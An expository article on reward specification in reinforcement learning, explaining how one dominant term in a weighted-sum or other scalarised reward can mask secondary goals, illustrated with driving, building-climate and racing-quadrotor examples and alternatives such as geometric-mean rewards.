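# Why a dominant objective can mask secondary requirements in a single scalar reward

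## How several goals are folded into one reward, and how one of them can mask the rest

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, called the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode, such as a drive, a flight or a game. Many algorithms discount later rewards so that they count less toward the return than earlier ones. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return.

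Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calls the task of writing the reward "reward specification" and observes that many researchers never face it, because they test their algorithms on benchmarks with predefined rewards. In a practical application, reward specification can determine whether the project works at all.

Practical applications also seldom have a single goal. A delivery robot should reach the door, keep clear of people and spare its battery, and it should not spill the soup. The usual learning algorithm expects one number per step all the same. So the designer gives each goal a term of its own, multiplies each term by a weight and adds up the results:

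r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here rᵢ is the score on goal i at the current step and wᵢ is its weight. A scalarisation is any rule that combines several terms into one number, the scalar reward. The weighted sum is by far the most common. In *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026) describe how rewards in control problems combine task progress, tracking of a target pose or speed, and control cost, and how a standard algorithm learns from the scalar alone. The algorithm cannot distinguish a reward of 3 that came from 5 − 2 from one that came from 3 + 0.

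That loss of detail matters most for a secondary requirement, a goal the designer wants met but ranks below another, as comfort ranks below safety in a car. A secondary requirement is masked when it has little or no effect on the learned behaviour because another term determines the combined reward or its learning signal. The policy then behaves much as if the requirement were missing from the formula, even though the designer included it with a positive weight.

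### A weight and the range behind it

The weighted sum carries over from single steps to whole episodes. Write Jᵢ(A) for the total of term i that policy A can expect over an episode. The difference in expected return between policies A and B is then

J(A) − J(B) = w₁[J₁(A) − J₁(B)] + … + wₙ[Jₙ(A) − Jₙ(B)]

When we compare the rewards of two policies, any term on which they score the same cancels. If two driving policies crash equally often, the crash term doesn't affect the choice between them, whether its weight is ten or ten million. If they differ on only one term, that term decides the choice, even if its weight is 1. Each term's effect on the comparison is its weight times the difference between the policies on that term, so a weight has no meaning unless we know the range over which its term can vary.

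Decision analysts, who help people choose between options such as flats or factory sites, worked this out long ago with the same formula. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, give the example of a tenant who values a drop in rent from $300 to $280 as much as a cut in distance from work from 15 miles to 5. The analyst scores each attribute from 0 (worst) to 100 (best). If the $20 covers 10 points and the 10 miles cover 50, rent needs five times the weight of distance for the two to balance. If 15 and 5 miles are instead the worst and best distances on the list, the same 10 miles cover all 100 points, and rent needs ten times the weight. The ratio doubles because the list of flats has changed, even though the tenant's preferences have not.

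If the span of value that an attribute covers is multiplied by T, the analyst has to multiply its weight by T too, then rescale all the weights to sum to one. For example, halving the span halves the weight before rescaling.

Swing weights take the range of each attribute into account. The analyst asks how much more a step from the worst to the best rent on the list is worth than a step from the worst to the best distance, rather than how important rent is. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, credit the swing method to von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards. They also stress that weights in this tradition are compensatory, so a high score on one attribute can make up for a poor score on another, at a rate set by the weights. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines such a rate as the amount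 one must gain on one objective to make up for doing less well on another. A reward designer can read weights as rates of this kind. "Safety matters a hundred times more than comfort" does not give a rate, because it leaves open how much safety and how much comfort are being compared.

People find it hard to adjust weights to ranges. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt had psychology students weigh six attributes of apartments and six of sites for a natural gas plant, then do it again after the range of one attribute had changed. For instance, the highest number of break-ins per year was 20 in one version and 15 in the other. Although the instructions told the students to take ranges into account, the 20 whose answers were usable did not adjust their weights as the rule requires. In a second experiment, with cars that differed on only two attributes, the researchers doubled one range and asked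 directly whether the weights should change. Most subjects said no. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suggest that people have a plausible range in mind and are reluctant to revise it when the stated range changes.

Later work found the same weakness in milder forms. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three ways of eliciting weights. Direct ratings of importance ignored the range, while swing weights and weights from explicit trade-offs responded to it, though less than they should. On an index where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means full adjustment, Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, reports Fischer's results as 0.12 for direct ratings, 0.62 for swing weights and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-offs. Parnell and Trainor (2009) remark that many analysts who do not know the mathematics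 set weights by importance alone. In a study with 336 participants, Sun and colleagues found that the weights from a trade-off procedure changed depending on which attribute was used as the reference.

These figures come from people judging flats and cars, so they do not carry over to reward design, but the mistake does. A reward designer will find it harder to avoid than the tenant, who has the list of flats. The designer does not know which policies the algorithm will end up comparing, and the range changes during training. Early policies may differ enormously in how often they crash, and late ones hardly at all, so a weight that suited the first week can be badly off in the second.

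### Forms of masking, and legitimate priority

A requirement can disappear in three different ways, and they call for different repairs.

Masking at the optimum occurs when the policy that maximizes the combined reward does not meet the secondary requirement. More training or a better algorithm will only produce that policy more reliably, so the fix has to be a change to the reward.

In masking in learning, the reward ranks the policies correctly and the best policy would meet the requirement, but the learner cannot detect the requirement's signal beside the dominant term. The algorithm's estimates are too noisy, or its updates too heavily driven by the dominant term, to reflect the correct ranking. More data or cleaner credit assignment can help without changing the priorities.

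Masking also occurs when the reward is the lowest score rather than the sum. Some designers use this minimum, r = min(r₁, …, rₙ), because a sum lets a good score on one goal make up for a bad score on another. But changes in the other scores don't affect the reward as long as those scores stay above the lowest. Suppose a policy scores 0.3 on safety, 0.5 on comfort and 0.8 on efficiency, so its reward is 0.3. The reward stays at 0.3 if comfort rises to 0.9 or efficiency falls to 0.4.

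Losing a requirement is not always a fault. When a child runs into the road, the car should brake hard even though this makes the passengers uncomfortable. This is legitimate priority, where the lower goal truly conflicts with the higher one and the stated priorities require the sacrifice. The loss is a fault if some available policy does as well on the higher goal and better on the lower. The Pareto front makes this test precise. It is the set of outcomes in which no goal can improve without another getting worse. A policy that falls short of the front could do better on at least one goal without doing worse on any other. Once a policy is on the front, the only remaining disagreement is over how much of one goal to give up for another.

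If all the weights in a sum are positive, the policy with the highest expected return always lies on the Pareto front, because improving one objective without worsening another would raise the total. Masking at the optimum therefore always involves a real conflict between objectives, and it is a fault only if the weights set a trade-off the designer would not defend. If a trained policy misses an improvement that would worsen no other objective, either learning fell short or the reward term did not measure what the designer had in mind. Using the lowest score as the reward does not guarantee a policy on the front, because once that score is as high as it can go, improving the others does not change the reward. With a weighted sum, some points on the front cannot be selected by any weights. In the Deep Sea Treasure benchmark, for example, no weights give a compromise.

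### Two cars

This constructed example uses round numbers to show how the forms of reward differ. Two driving policies each crash in 5% of episodes, but one drives jerkily and the other smoothly. A crash subtracts 100 points. The comfort term has a weight of 1 and gives the smooth policy 0.6 points per episode and the jerky policy 0.

The jerky car's expected reward is −5 and the smooth car's is −4.4. The crash terms cancel, so only the comfort gain separates the two, and an exact optimiser picks the smooth car. Weighting crashes a hundred times more heavily than comfort does not affect its choice.

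A learner that has only sampled returns has to detect a gain of 0.6 amid much larger random variation from crashes. The crash term is −100 in 5% of episodes and 0 in the rest, so its standard deviation is 100 × √(0.05 × 0.95), or about 21.8 points per episode. If the learner averages n episodes for each car, the standard error of the difference between the averages is √2 × 21.8 / √n. The gain equals two standard errors when n is about 10,600 episodes per car. Even then, the measured difference will fall short of two standard errors about half the time.

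With smaller samples, chance differences in crashes can mask the comfort gain during learning, even when nothing is wrong with the reward. Over 100 episodes, a single crash moves the average by one point, which is more than the entire comfort gain. The smooth car therefore scores lower if it crashes even once more than the jerky car, which happens in about 43% of such comparisons.

Real algorithms are usually less crude than a comparison of episode totals, so 10,600 is not a forecast for them. Many train a critic, a second function that predicts the return from the current situation. The learner uses this prediction as a baseline to estimate an action's advantage, which is how much better it did than the average alternative. This removes much of the bad luck unrelated to the action. If the comfort reward arrives at every step, the algorithm can also credit a smooth turn within moments of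 making it. In simulation, the designer can run both cars through the same traffic, so that unlucky episodes partly cancel. However, the critic has to learn from the same scattered returns, and an error of one point in its estimate of crash losses is larger than the gain it should help to find.

Another remedy is to keep the reward terms separate for longer. Nauman and colleagues store each step's terms separately and recompute the reward many times, multiplying the weights by random factors between 0.25 and 4 and telling the agent which weights apply. On 23 simulated control tasks, this raised performance on the original reward by around 10%. The separate terms evidently contain useful information that is lost when they are combined into one number. The result is only indirect evidence about masking, because the gain is in the original total and not in any one neglected term.

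If gentler braking raises the smooth car's crash risk from 5% to 5.1%, its expected crash penalty rises by 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 points. The comfort gain is still 0.6, so the smooth car scores half a point higher than the jerky one. It scores higher as long as the crash penalty is below 600. Above 600, the jerky car has the best policy, and comfort is masked at the optimum.

Whether that is a fault depends on what the designer meant. A designer who would accept no added crash risk for any amount of comfort has a lexicographic order in mind, in which a lower goal counts only between options that are equal on every higher one. The jerky car is then the right choice whatever the penalty, and a penalty of 100 selects the wrong car. A designer who would accept one more crash in a thousand short test drives on a closed track, in return for a ride that does not make passengers sick, has set the penalty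 too high at 1,000.

Raising the penalty as a precaution also makes the secondary goal harder to learn. The scatter of the returns grows in proportion to the penalty, so the number of episodes the learner needs grows with the square of the penalty. When both cars crash equally often, the learner needs about 380,000 episodes per policy to detect the same 0.6-point advantage at a penalty of 600, and more than a million at 1,000. If the smooth car crashes 5.1% of the time and the penalty is 500, it is still better by 0.1 points, but the crude comparison would take between nine and ten million episodes to establish that. As the penalty rises, the benefit of smoothness can therefore become too hard to detect long before driving smoothly would lower the expected return.

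### Dividing the total by its own scale

People usually normalise rewards of very different sizes, rescaling them by a range, a standard deviation or a baseline. Rescaling the total after the terms are added has quite different effects from rescaling each term before they are added.

The best-known method of the first kind is Pop-Art, which van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016). They wanted a single program to learn many Atari games, whose rewards vary widely in size. In Pong the rewards are −1 and +1, while in Ms. Pac-Man one ghost can be worth 1,600. Earlier work had clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, which made learning stable but changed the objective. An agent trained on clipped rewards in effect maximises how often it scores rather than how much, and it sometimes plays visibly differently.

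Pop-Art does not change the objective. The algorithm keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the value network's targets, and trains the network on (target − μ)/σ. Whenever μ and σ change, it multiplies the last layer's weights by σ/σ_new and corrects the offset to match, so that every prediction in the original units stays the same. This is meant to control the size of the updates. Van Hasselt and colleagues show that with ordinary gradient descent, doubling the size of the targets needlessly quadruples the updates to the network's lower layers. Pop-Art also limits the effect of an extreme target. If the running averages move one ten-thousandth of the way towards each new observation, the normalised target always stays between −100 and 100.

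*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) reports a test of Pop-Art on Catch, a small game, using A2C, an algorithm that trains a policy and a critic together. When the experimenters multiplied all rewards by 1,000, plain A2C scored 0.002 and A2C with Pop-Art scored 0.996. Both did well at the natural scale, and both scored close to a random player when rewards were reduced to a thousandth of it, so in this test Pop-Art helped only when rewards were too large. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) found that Adam, the optimiser most deep-learning systems use, already seemed to neutralise many of the differences in overall scale because it adapts the size of its own steps.

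Normalizing the reward this way does not help with the two cars. Dividing the total by its standard deviation of 21.8 reduces the crash penalty from 100 points to 4.59 and the comfort gain from 0.6 to 0.0275, so their ratio stays at about 167 to 1. Subtracting a mean doesn't help either, because it shifts both cars' totals by the same amount. The noise shrinks by the same factor as the signal, so the learner still needs 10,600 episodes. Pop-Art corrects a reward whose units are unsuitable for the network, but masking depends on the proportions between the terms inside the reward, which Pop-Art leaves unchanged.

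Unlike other methods that act on the total reward, clipping changes the proportions between its parts. If the crash penalty and the comfort points arrive at different steps, clipping turns −100 into −1 and leaves 0.6 unchanged. This makes comfort easy to learn, but it also makes the crash penalty a hundred times smaller without anyone having decided to reduce it.

Van Hasselt and colleagues do see a use for normalisation in networks with several outputs, where separate scales can distinguish each component's natural magnitude from its importance. *Return-based Scaling* applied Pop-Art this way to networks with several value predictions, keeping separate statistics for each. The components must still be separate outputs when they are normalised, so the method cannot recover them from a sum the environment has already computed.

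### Scaling each term before the sum

Suppose the designer of the two cars scales each term to between 0 and 1 before adding them, and gives both a weight of 1. A crash now subtracts 1 point, and the comfort gain is 0.6 points. The standard deviation from crashes falls to 0.218, and the learner can tell the cars apart almost immediately.

Changing the scale has also changed the trade-off between comfort and safety. A comfort gain of 0.6 now balances 60 percentage points of crash risk, so a smooth car that crashes in half of all episodes scores higher than a jerky car that crashes in one of twenty. Equal weights on equal scales set a trade-off just as any other weights do, and no carmaker would accept this one. The designer can restore the priority on safety by giving the crash term a weight of 100, but this brings back the original reward, with its masking and its 10,600 episodes.

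| Reward for the two cars | Cost of a crash | Comfort gain | Added crash risk that cancels the gain | Episodes per policy to detect the gain at equal crash rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, penalty 100 | 100 | 0.6 | 0.6 percentage points | about 10,600 |
| Total divided by its standard deviation | 4.59 | 0.0275 | 0.6 percentage points | about 10,600 |
| Each term from 0 to 1, equal weights | 1 | 0.6 | 60 percentage points | 1 or 2 |
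| Original, penalty 600 | 600 | 0.6 | 0.1 percentage points | about 380,000 |
| Original, penalty 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.06 percentage points | about 1.06 million |

The last two columns trade off against each other, and rescaling alone cannot remove the trade-off. As long as the learner learns only from the noisy total, lowering its tolerance for crashes makes differences in comfort harder to detect.

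Scaling by the observed range can also create a dominant term where there was none. Monat gives an example with three real car models. A buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The Accord costs $16,100, the Saturn $16,000 and the Cavalier $15,900. If each attribute is scaled so that the worst car gets 0 and the best gets 10, the Cavalier wins with 7.0 points against 4.08 for the Saturn, although its only advantage over either rival is a price difference that hardly any buyer would notice. The scaling makes a $200 gap count for the full 10 points, so price outweighs three attributes on which the cars really differ.

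In theory, the buyer should reduce the weight on price to suit its narrow range. Monat calculates the correct weight as 0.179, which makes the Accord win easily. But if the buyer adjusts only as far as Fischer's subjects did with swing weights, price keeps a weight of about 0.507 and the Cavalier still wins, 5.07 to 4.94. Monat concludes that analysts should stop asking people to adjust weights and should use fixed scales instead, with endpoints based on the buyer's experience of what a terrible and an excellent price would be, not on the available options. This contradicts the standard advice in the field, which Fischer shares, that scales based on the actual options are the natural ones. For rewards, there is a good case for Monat's approach, since the options keep changing while the agent learns.

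Dividing each term by its standard deviation can change the terms' relative weights as the policy changes. At a crash rate of 5%, the standard deviation of the crash term (1 for a crash, 0 otherwise) is 0.218, so the penalty for a crash is 4.59 after scaling. If training lowers the crash rate to 1%, the standard deviation falls to about 0.1 and the penalty rises to about 10, more than double, although the designer has changed nothing. A comfort term that barely varies under the current policy has a standard deviation near zero, so dividing by it turns trivial fluctuations into large rewards. Designers who train language models on a sum of normalised rewards must also choose what to divide by what, and when.

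### A baseline controller as the yardstick

A third possibility is to measure a term against what an ordinary, competent controller achieves. Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues (2026), in *Building2Building*, do this for one of the two terms in a suite of 6,000 simulated buildings, from single-family houses to medium-sized offices, in which an agent runs the heating, ventilation and air-conditioning. Each building should be comfortable and should save energy. The designers wanted one weight to express the same trade-off everywhere, which raw energy figures do not allow, because consumption depends on the building, its equipment and the climate. Their reward at time t is

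r(t) = − (1 / (Z·τ_T)) · Σ [T_z(t) − T_z^target(t)]² − (w_E / τ_E) · E(t)

The sum runs over the building's Z zones. T_z is a zone's temperature, T_z^target is its target temperature, E is the energy used per square metre, and w_E is the weight on energy. The constants τ_E and τ_T normalise the energy and comfort terms. τ_E is the average energy that a conventional reactive controller uses per step in the same type of building and the same climate. Taboga and colleagues set τ_T to 1 because, they reason, a difference of one degree means the same in any building. Only the energy scale therefore depends on the baseline controller, while the comfort scale is based on what a degree means, much as Monat recommends.

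The formula does let a designer judge the energy weight in degrees, which a bare coefficient on watt-hours would not. An agent that uses as much energy as the baseline receives a penalty of w_E per step. The penalty for having every zone one degree off target is 1, and for two degrees it is 4, because the deviation is squared. At w_E = 0.5, using as much energy as the baseline is therefore penalized as much as being about 0.7 degrees off in every zone. At w_E = 5, the equivalent is about 2.2 degrees. The energy term also stays within the same order of magnitude from one building to the next.

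The same weight can produce different behaviour in different buildings. Taboga and colleagues trained agents with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, at energy weights of 0, 0.5, 1 and 5 in two types of building. Energy consumption fell as the weight rose. Temperatures hardly changed in the medium office, but in the small office, at high weights, the agent switched the system off and left the temperature uncontrolled.

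Dividing energy use by τ_E, the baseline's average consumption, puts all buildings on the same energy scale, but the tradeoff between energy and comfort still differs between buildings as much as before. The choice between two policies depends on how much energy one saves over the other and how many degrees the indoor temperature moves away from the comfortable range as a result. Both depend on the walls, the climate and the equipment, so some buildings can save much more energy than others before anyone feels it.

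It is harder to tell which form of masking occurred in the small office. If the building's temperature drifts only a little when left alone, switching off may be the best policy under a weight of 5, in which case comfort was masked at the optimum. But a squared penalty grows quickly as the office gets colder, and PPO may just as well have settled early on saving energy by switching off and never found the policies that do better on both counts. Comparing trained agents does not separate the two explanations. That would require scoring a policy that keeps the temperature reasonably steady under the same reward and checking whether it beats switching off. Taboga and colleagues trained agents with different weights, examined their behavior, and kept a weight of 0.5 for the benchmark because at that value no agent in their small test set went wrong in any building or climate, in winter or summer.

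## A racing quadrotor trained with penalties of a billion

A quadrotor is a small aircraft with four propellers. An on-board controller keeps it level by correcting the motors hundreds or thousands of times a second. The pilot sets a rate of rotation about each of three axes (roll, pitch and yaw), and the controller finds motor commands that produce it. Most small drones use a PID controller, a classical formula that reacts to the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. In *Neuroflight*, Koch, Mancuso and Bestavros (2019) replaced the PID controller with a small neural network, trained it by reinforcement learning in simulation and flew it on NF1, a 432-gram racing drone.

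The main goal is to track the pilot's commands. Smooth motor commands are a secondary but important requirement, because rapid switching repeatedly changes a motor's speed, which draws excess current into the windings and heats them until the insulation fails and the motor burns out. An agent rewarded only for a small tracking error tends to switch rapidly because it constantly corrects itself.

### Three terms, then five

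Koch and colleagues began with a reward of three terms: a penalty equal to the squared error on each axis, up to 300 points per step for low motor output, and up to 20,000 points for steady commands. The agent earned the steadiness points only while its error on every axis stayed inside a set band. They needed the low-output term because the simulator pins the drone at its centre of mass, so any four equal commands hold it still, even if they would make a real drone climb.

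They found the weights by experiment and called the balancing "an exercise of its own". When they penalised the number of oscillations or the jerk, but not the size of the swings, the motor commands could come to resemble a slow square wave, with fewer oscillations but equally violent swings. The final reward cut the step-to-step change in motor commands by 88% in simulation, compared with training on tracking error alone. But results varied drastically with the random seed, and the network they used in flight was the best of three.

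A later version had five terms. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *How to Train your Quadrotor*, reproduce it as the baseline for their own work. Motor commands run from 0 (off) to 1 (full power), and the reward at each step is the plain sum of these terms:

| Term | Points per step |
|---|---|
| Jumps in motor command | −100 × the largest change in any one motor's command |
| Low output | 1,000 × (1 − the average command), only while the error is inside the band |
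| Tracking | the previous error minus the current error, in degrees per second |
| Over-driving | −1,000,000,000 × the total command above 1 |
| Motor at zero | −1,000,000,000 × the number of motors at exactly 0, whenever the pilot wants the drone to rotate |

The over-driving term can apply because the network's raw output may exceed 1 before the software clips it.

The penalty for a full-range jump, from off to full power in one step, is 100 points. The penalty for leaving one motor at zero for one step is a billion points, as much as for ten million full-range jumps. Koch and colleagues trained their original network for ten million steps, so stopping one motor for a single step would be penalized as much as switching a motor between off and full power at every step of such a run. Exceeding full power by one ten-millionth carries the same penalty as one full-range jump.

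Tracking is the main goal but has the smallest term. Over an episode, the term nearly cancels, because each degree per second of error is subtracted when it appears and added back if it later disappears. Only discounting prevents complete cancellation. At the discount of 0.99 per step in Koch and colleagues' original set-up, the term amounts to a penalty of 1% of the current error at each step. A steady error of 10 degrees per second therefore incurs a penalty of 0.1 points per step, the same as a jump of one thousandth of a motor's range. Most of the incentive to track comes from the low-output term, which adds hundreds of points per step but only inside the error band.

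### One usable agent out of dozens

Of dozens of agents trained this way, only one proved controllable on the real drone. Koch and colleagues had to find it by trial flights, and Mysore and colleagues obtained a copy. It tracked well, with an average error of 5.19 degrees per second against 5.01 for a tuned PID controller. But its motor commands oscillated strongly, with a peak near 330 Hz, and the drone drew 22.87 amps in a hover test, nearly three times the 8.07 amps it drew under PID control. The motors overheated, so Mysore and colleagues had to limit their tests of the agent.

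The agent achieved the primary goal but not the secondary one, smoothness, even though the reward had a separate term for it. Mysore and colleagues attribute this to the reward, whose terms they describe as "adversarial" and on vastly different scales. They suggest that so much tuning produced fragile optima that broke down outside the simulator.

The billion-point penalties should do no harm at the optimum. Two policies that never over-drive or stop a motor score zero on both terms, so the terms cancel, as the crash terms did for the two cars. The choice between such policies depends on the smaller terms, which undervalue smoothness. Inside the band, lowering the average command by one percentage point gains 10 points per step, enough to offset the penalty for a jump of 10% of the range at every step. The jump penalty also counts only the largest change among the four motors. If one motor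 jumps by 10%, the other three can jump by up to 10% with no added penalty, which is a small-scale case of masking by the minimum.

The large penalties can seriously hinder learning. The low-output term pushes the motor commands towards zero, where a billion-point penalty begins, and the random noise that the agent adds to its commands to explore can trigger it. If one step in a million leaves one motor at zero, the expected penalty is 1,000 points per step, with a standard deviation of about a million. A smoother policy whose largest jump is smaller by a tenth of the range gains 10 points per step. By the same crude comparison as for the two cars, the learner would need about 80 billion steps per policy to detect that gain. A critic reduces the number, but it has to fit returns that range from single points to billions. The problem disappears once the agent reliably avoids both events.

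Two facts suggest that masking does not fully explain the oscillations. First, according to Mysore and colleagues, the five-term reward consistently gave smooth control in simulation, and the oscillations appeared in real flight. If the agent had been unable to detect the smoothness term at all, its control would have been rough in simulation too. Second, the agent received the current error and the latest change in error, but not its own previous command, so it could not determine how much its next command would differ from the last. Raising the smoothness weight would not have supplied that information.

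Mysore and colleagues checked how far the simulator could be the cause. They took 160 half-second segments from real flights, played the recorded motor commands back in simulation and measured how far the simulated rotation drifted from the real one. After 0.003 seconds, about two control steps, the gap was 3 degrees per second, smaller than the agents' tracking error in simulation. The gap grew large over longer periods. They conclude that the simulator is accurate enough over the controller's reaction time. This makes a bad reward the more likely cause but does not prove it.

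### Multiplying the scores

Their replacement, RE+AL (for "REinforcement-based transferable Agents through Learning"), has three scores. Each is 1 − p, where p is a penalty, clipped to between 0 and 1.

- For tracking, p is the error divided by 300 degrees per second, so any error of 300 or more scores 0.
- For thrust, p is each motor's distance from 0.34, the average thrust at which the drone hovered under PID control.
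- For smoothness, p is the change in each motor's command since the last step.

The thrust and smoothness scores are geometric means over the four motors, and the reward is the geometric mean of the three scores. For K scores the general formula is

g(r) = [min(1, r₁ + ε) × … × min(1, r_K + ε)]^(1/K)

where ε is a small number that keeps the product from being exactly zero. The K-th root keeps the result on the same scale however many scores there are. Without it, ten scores of 0.8 would multiply to 0.11.

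Suppose one policy scores 0.9 on tracking and 0.1 on smoothness, and another scores 0.45 on both. The first has the higher average (0.5 versus 0.45), so a sum with equal weights selects it. The second has the higher geometric mean (0.45 versus √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3), so the product selects it instead.

Mysore and colleagues write that an agent can no longer offset a poor score on one objective with a better score on another. This is strictly true only when the poor score is zero. Above zero, the agent can still trade one score for another, but in ratios. If smoothness falls from 0.2 to 0.1, tracking must double to compensate, which is impossible if tracking is already above 0.5, because no score exceeds 1. The lower one score falls, the more the other must rise to offset a further drop of the same size, whereas in a weighted sum the required rise stays the same.

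Rescaling a score does not change its influence on a product. If we ignore ε and the cap at 1, making every smoothness score ten times smaller would shrink every reward by the same factor, ∛10 for three scores, and leave the ranking of policies unchanged. In a weighted sum, the same change would cut the weight of smoothness to a tenth.

Adding a constant to a score changes its influence on the product. A rise from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles the product. If the designer first adds 0.5 to the score, the same rise goes from 0.7 to 0.9 and increases the product by only 29%. Mysore and colleagues point out that designers can use such shifts, along with clipping, to rank goals.

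They can also do it by accident, because the constant of 300 works as a weight. If the tracking error grows from 30 to 60 degrees per second, the score falls from 0.9 to 0.8, a loss of 11%. With a constant of 100, it would fall from 0.7 to 0.4, a loss of 43%. The designer no longer chooses coefficients but still has to choose what counts as complete failure, and that choice sets the trade-off, as Monat's endpoints did for the car buyer.

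### The new agents in flight

Every RE+AL agent that Mysore and colleagues transferred to the drone could fly, so they did not need to search for one that happened to work. Training took under 50 minutes instead of nearly nine hours.

| Real flights | Average tracking error (degrees per second) | Current (amps) |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned PID controller | 5.01 | 8.07 |
| Best Neuroflight agent | 5.19 | 22.87 |
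| RE+AL agents | 4.20 ± 1.14 | 5.86 ± 3.10 |

The oscillations in the motor commands were now much weaker and peaked at about 130 Hz. The drop in current relative to the Neuroflight agent is far larger than the spread among RE+AL agents. The advantage over PID is less certain, since 8.07 amps is within one standard deviation of the RE+AL average. The same is true of tracking, where 5.19 is within one standard deviation of 4.20. The Neuroflight baseline is a single agent, so it is unknown how much a second usable one would have differed.

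The flights also can't show how much of the improvement came from multiplication, because several other things changed. The new agent's inputs included the drone's current rotation, its acceleration and the previous motor command. The old agents practised on a single step up to a random rate of rotation and back, while the new ones followed a constantly varying signal that resembled a pilot's commands. The new reward also replaced five terms with three bounded scores and dropped both billion-point penalties. Training a drone on the plain sum of the three new scores, with everything else unchanged, would isolate the effect of multiplying them.

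Some RE+AL agents still favoured yaw at the expense of roll and pitch, and a large requested change in yaw could jolt the drone on the other two axes, though the pilot recovered easily each time. The three axes share a single tracking score, so multiplying scores together does not stop an agent from neglecting one axis in favour of another. That score combines the three errors by adding their fourth powers and taking the fourth root, which makes the largest error dominate. With a yaw error of 200 degrees per second, a roll error of 20 raises the combined error by only 0.005. Mysore and colleagues do not offer this explanation, but it fits the jolts, which came when the yaw error would have been largest.

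### Four benchmarks, three algorithms

Mysore and colleagues ran a more controlled test in four standard simulations. HalfCheetah and Ant simulate walking robots, which are rewarded for making progress, using little electricity, keeping their joints off their limits and not falling. In Pendulum, the agent must balance a pole upright with little speed and torque. In Acrobot, it must balance two linked arms upright at low speed. They trained agents on either a sum or a product of these terms, using three algorithms (PPO, DDPG and SAC), and then scored every agent on both measures.

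Results varied less between random seeds for the product-trained agents in 19 of the 24 comparisons, and in 13 of those the spread fell by more than half. The 24 comparisons are really 12 pairs of training runs, each scored twice. A small spread is also no virtue in itself, since agents that all fail in the same way have one too. The averages say more:

| Task and algorithm | Scored on the sum: sum-trained | Scored on the sum: product-trained | Scored on the product: sum-trained | Scored on the product: product-trained |
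|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 1,875 | 1,435 | 602 | 644 |
| Ant, SAC | 1,300 | −138 | 743 | 197 |
| Acrobot, DDPG | 463 | 649 | 36 | 154 |
| Acrobot, PPO | 462 | 514 | 22 | 101 |
| Acrobot, SAC | 513 | 736 | 31 | 180 |
| Pendulum, DDPG | 298 | 349 | 69 | 100 |
| Pendulum, SAC | 416 | 405 | 120 | 116 |

On HalfCheetah with PPO, each group did better on the measure it had trained on. The agents trained on the sum made more progress by pushing their joints to the limit more often and using more electricity. Under the benchmark's weights, the extra progress outweighs both of these, so the neglect of the secondary requirements looks like masking at the optimum, or like legitimate priority if one agrees with the weights.

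Acrobot differs from the other three tests and is the cleanest of the four, because both groups had identical normalised terms with no tuned weights. The product-trained agents did better with all three algorithms, even when scored on the sum, so the sum-trained agents had not found the best policy for their own reward. Mysore and colleagues report that they got stuck in local optima, where every small change makes the score worse although much better policies exist. One example might be an arm that hangs motionless, which earns the full score for low speed. In a product, that score adds almost nothing while the arm points down.

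Some of the Pendulum agents trained on the sum balanced the pole but ignored speed and torque, while those trained on the product always took both into account. With DDPG and PPO, the agents trained on the product also scored higher on the sum on average, so at least with those algorithms, a high sum did not require ignoring speed and torque.

In nine of the 12 pairs, the agents trained on the product had the higher average product, and in six they had the higher average sum. Agents should do well on the measure they trained on, so the six wins on the sum are better evidence that multiplication can help learning itself. Outside Acrobot, though, the sum used hand-tuned weights and the product used normalised terms, so part of the difference may come from the normalisation.

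The product failed most clearly on Ant with SAC, where the agents got stuck early in training and never recovered. SAC failed in the same way when Mysore and colleagues used only the normalised progress score as the reward, so the problem seems to lie in that score rather than in the multiplication. Two thirds of the PPO agents trained on Ant with the ordinary sum also got stuck.

### When one score is near zero

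In a product, one failing goal can mask the others, because while its score is close to zero, improvements in the other scores hardly change the reward. Suppose ε is 0.001 and the drone spins so fast that its tracking score is 0. If the thrust score rises from 0.5 to 0.9 with smoothness at 0.5, the reward rises from 0.063 to 0.077. With perfect tracking, the same improvement would raise the reward from 0.63 to 0.77, an increase ten times as large.

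That may be what the designer wants, provided the reward gives the agent a usable signal for improving the failing score. Just above zero it does, because the geometric mean is very steep there. But clipping gives every error above 300 degrees per second a score of 0, so slowing a spin from 900 to 400 does not raise the score, and an untrained agent may well begin in this flat region. The small ε preserves only a faint signal from thrust and smoothness, which does not help the agent reduce the error. Mysore and colleagues also end an episode early when the tracking error grows too large. Since every step gives a positive reward, an agent that loses control misses the reward from the remaining steps, which gives it an incentive to avoid the flat region.

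### Fulfillment Priority Logic

Five years later, two of the same researchers helped develop a more general rule that includes the geometric mean as one setting. *Closing the intent-to-behavior gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic* (El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso, 2025) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement-learning experts designed rewards by trial and error. It proposes that designers instead specify logical relations between goals. Each goal gets a fulfilment, a number from 0 (complete failure) to 1 (complete success), and the designer combines these numbers with operators for "and", "or", "not" and priority.

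"And" is a power mean. For n fulfilments it is

μ_p = [(f₁^p + … + f_n^p) / n]^(1/p)

The power mean becomes stricter as its exponent p falls. It is the ordinary average at p = 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, is the harmonic mean at p = −1, and approaches the lowest score as p falls without limit. The logic allows only p ≤ 0 for "and". It defines "not" as 1 − f and derives "or" from "and" by negation, since A or B is true unless both are false.

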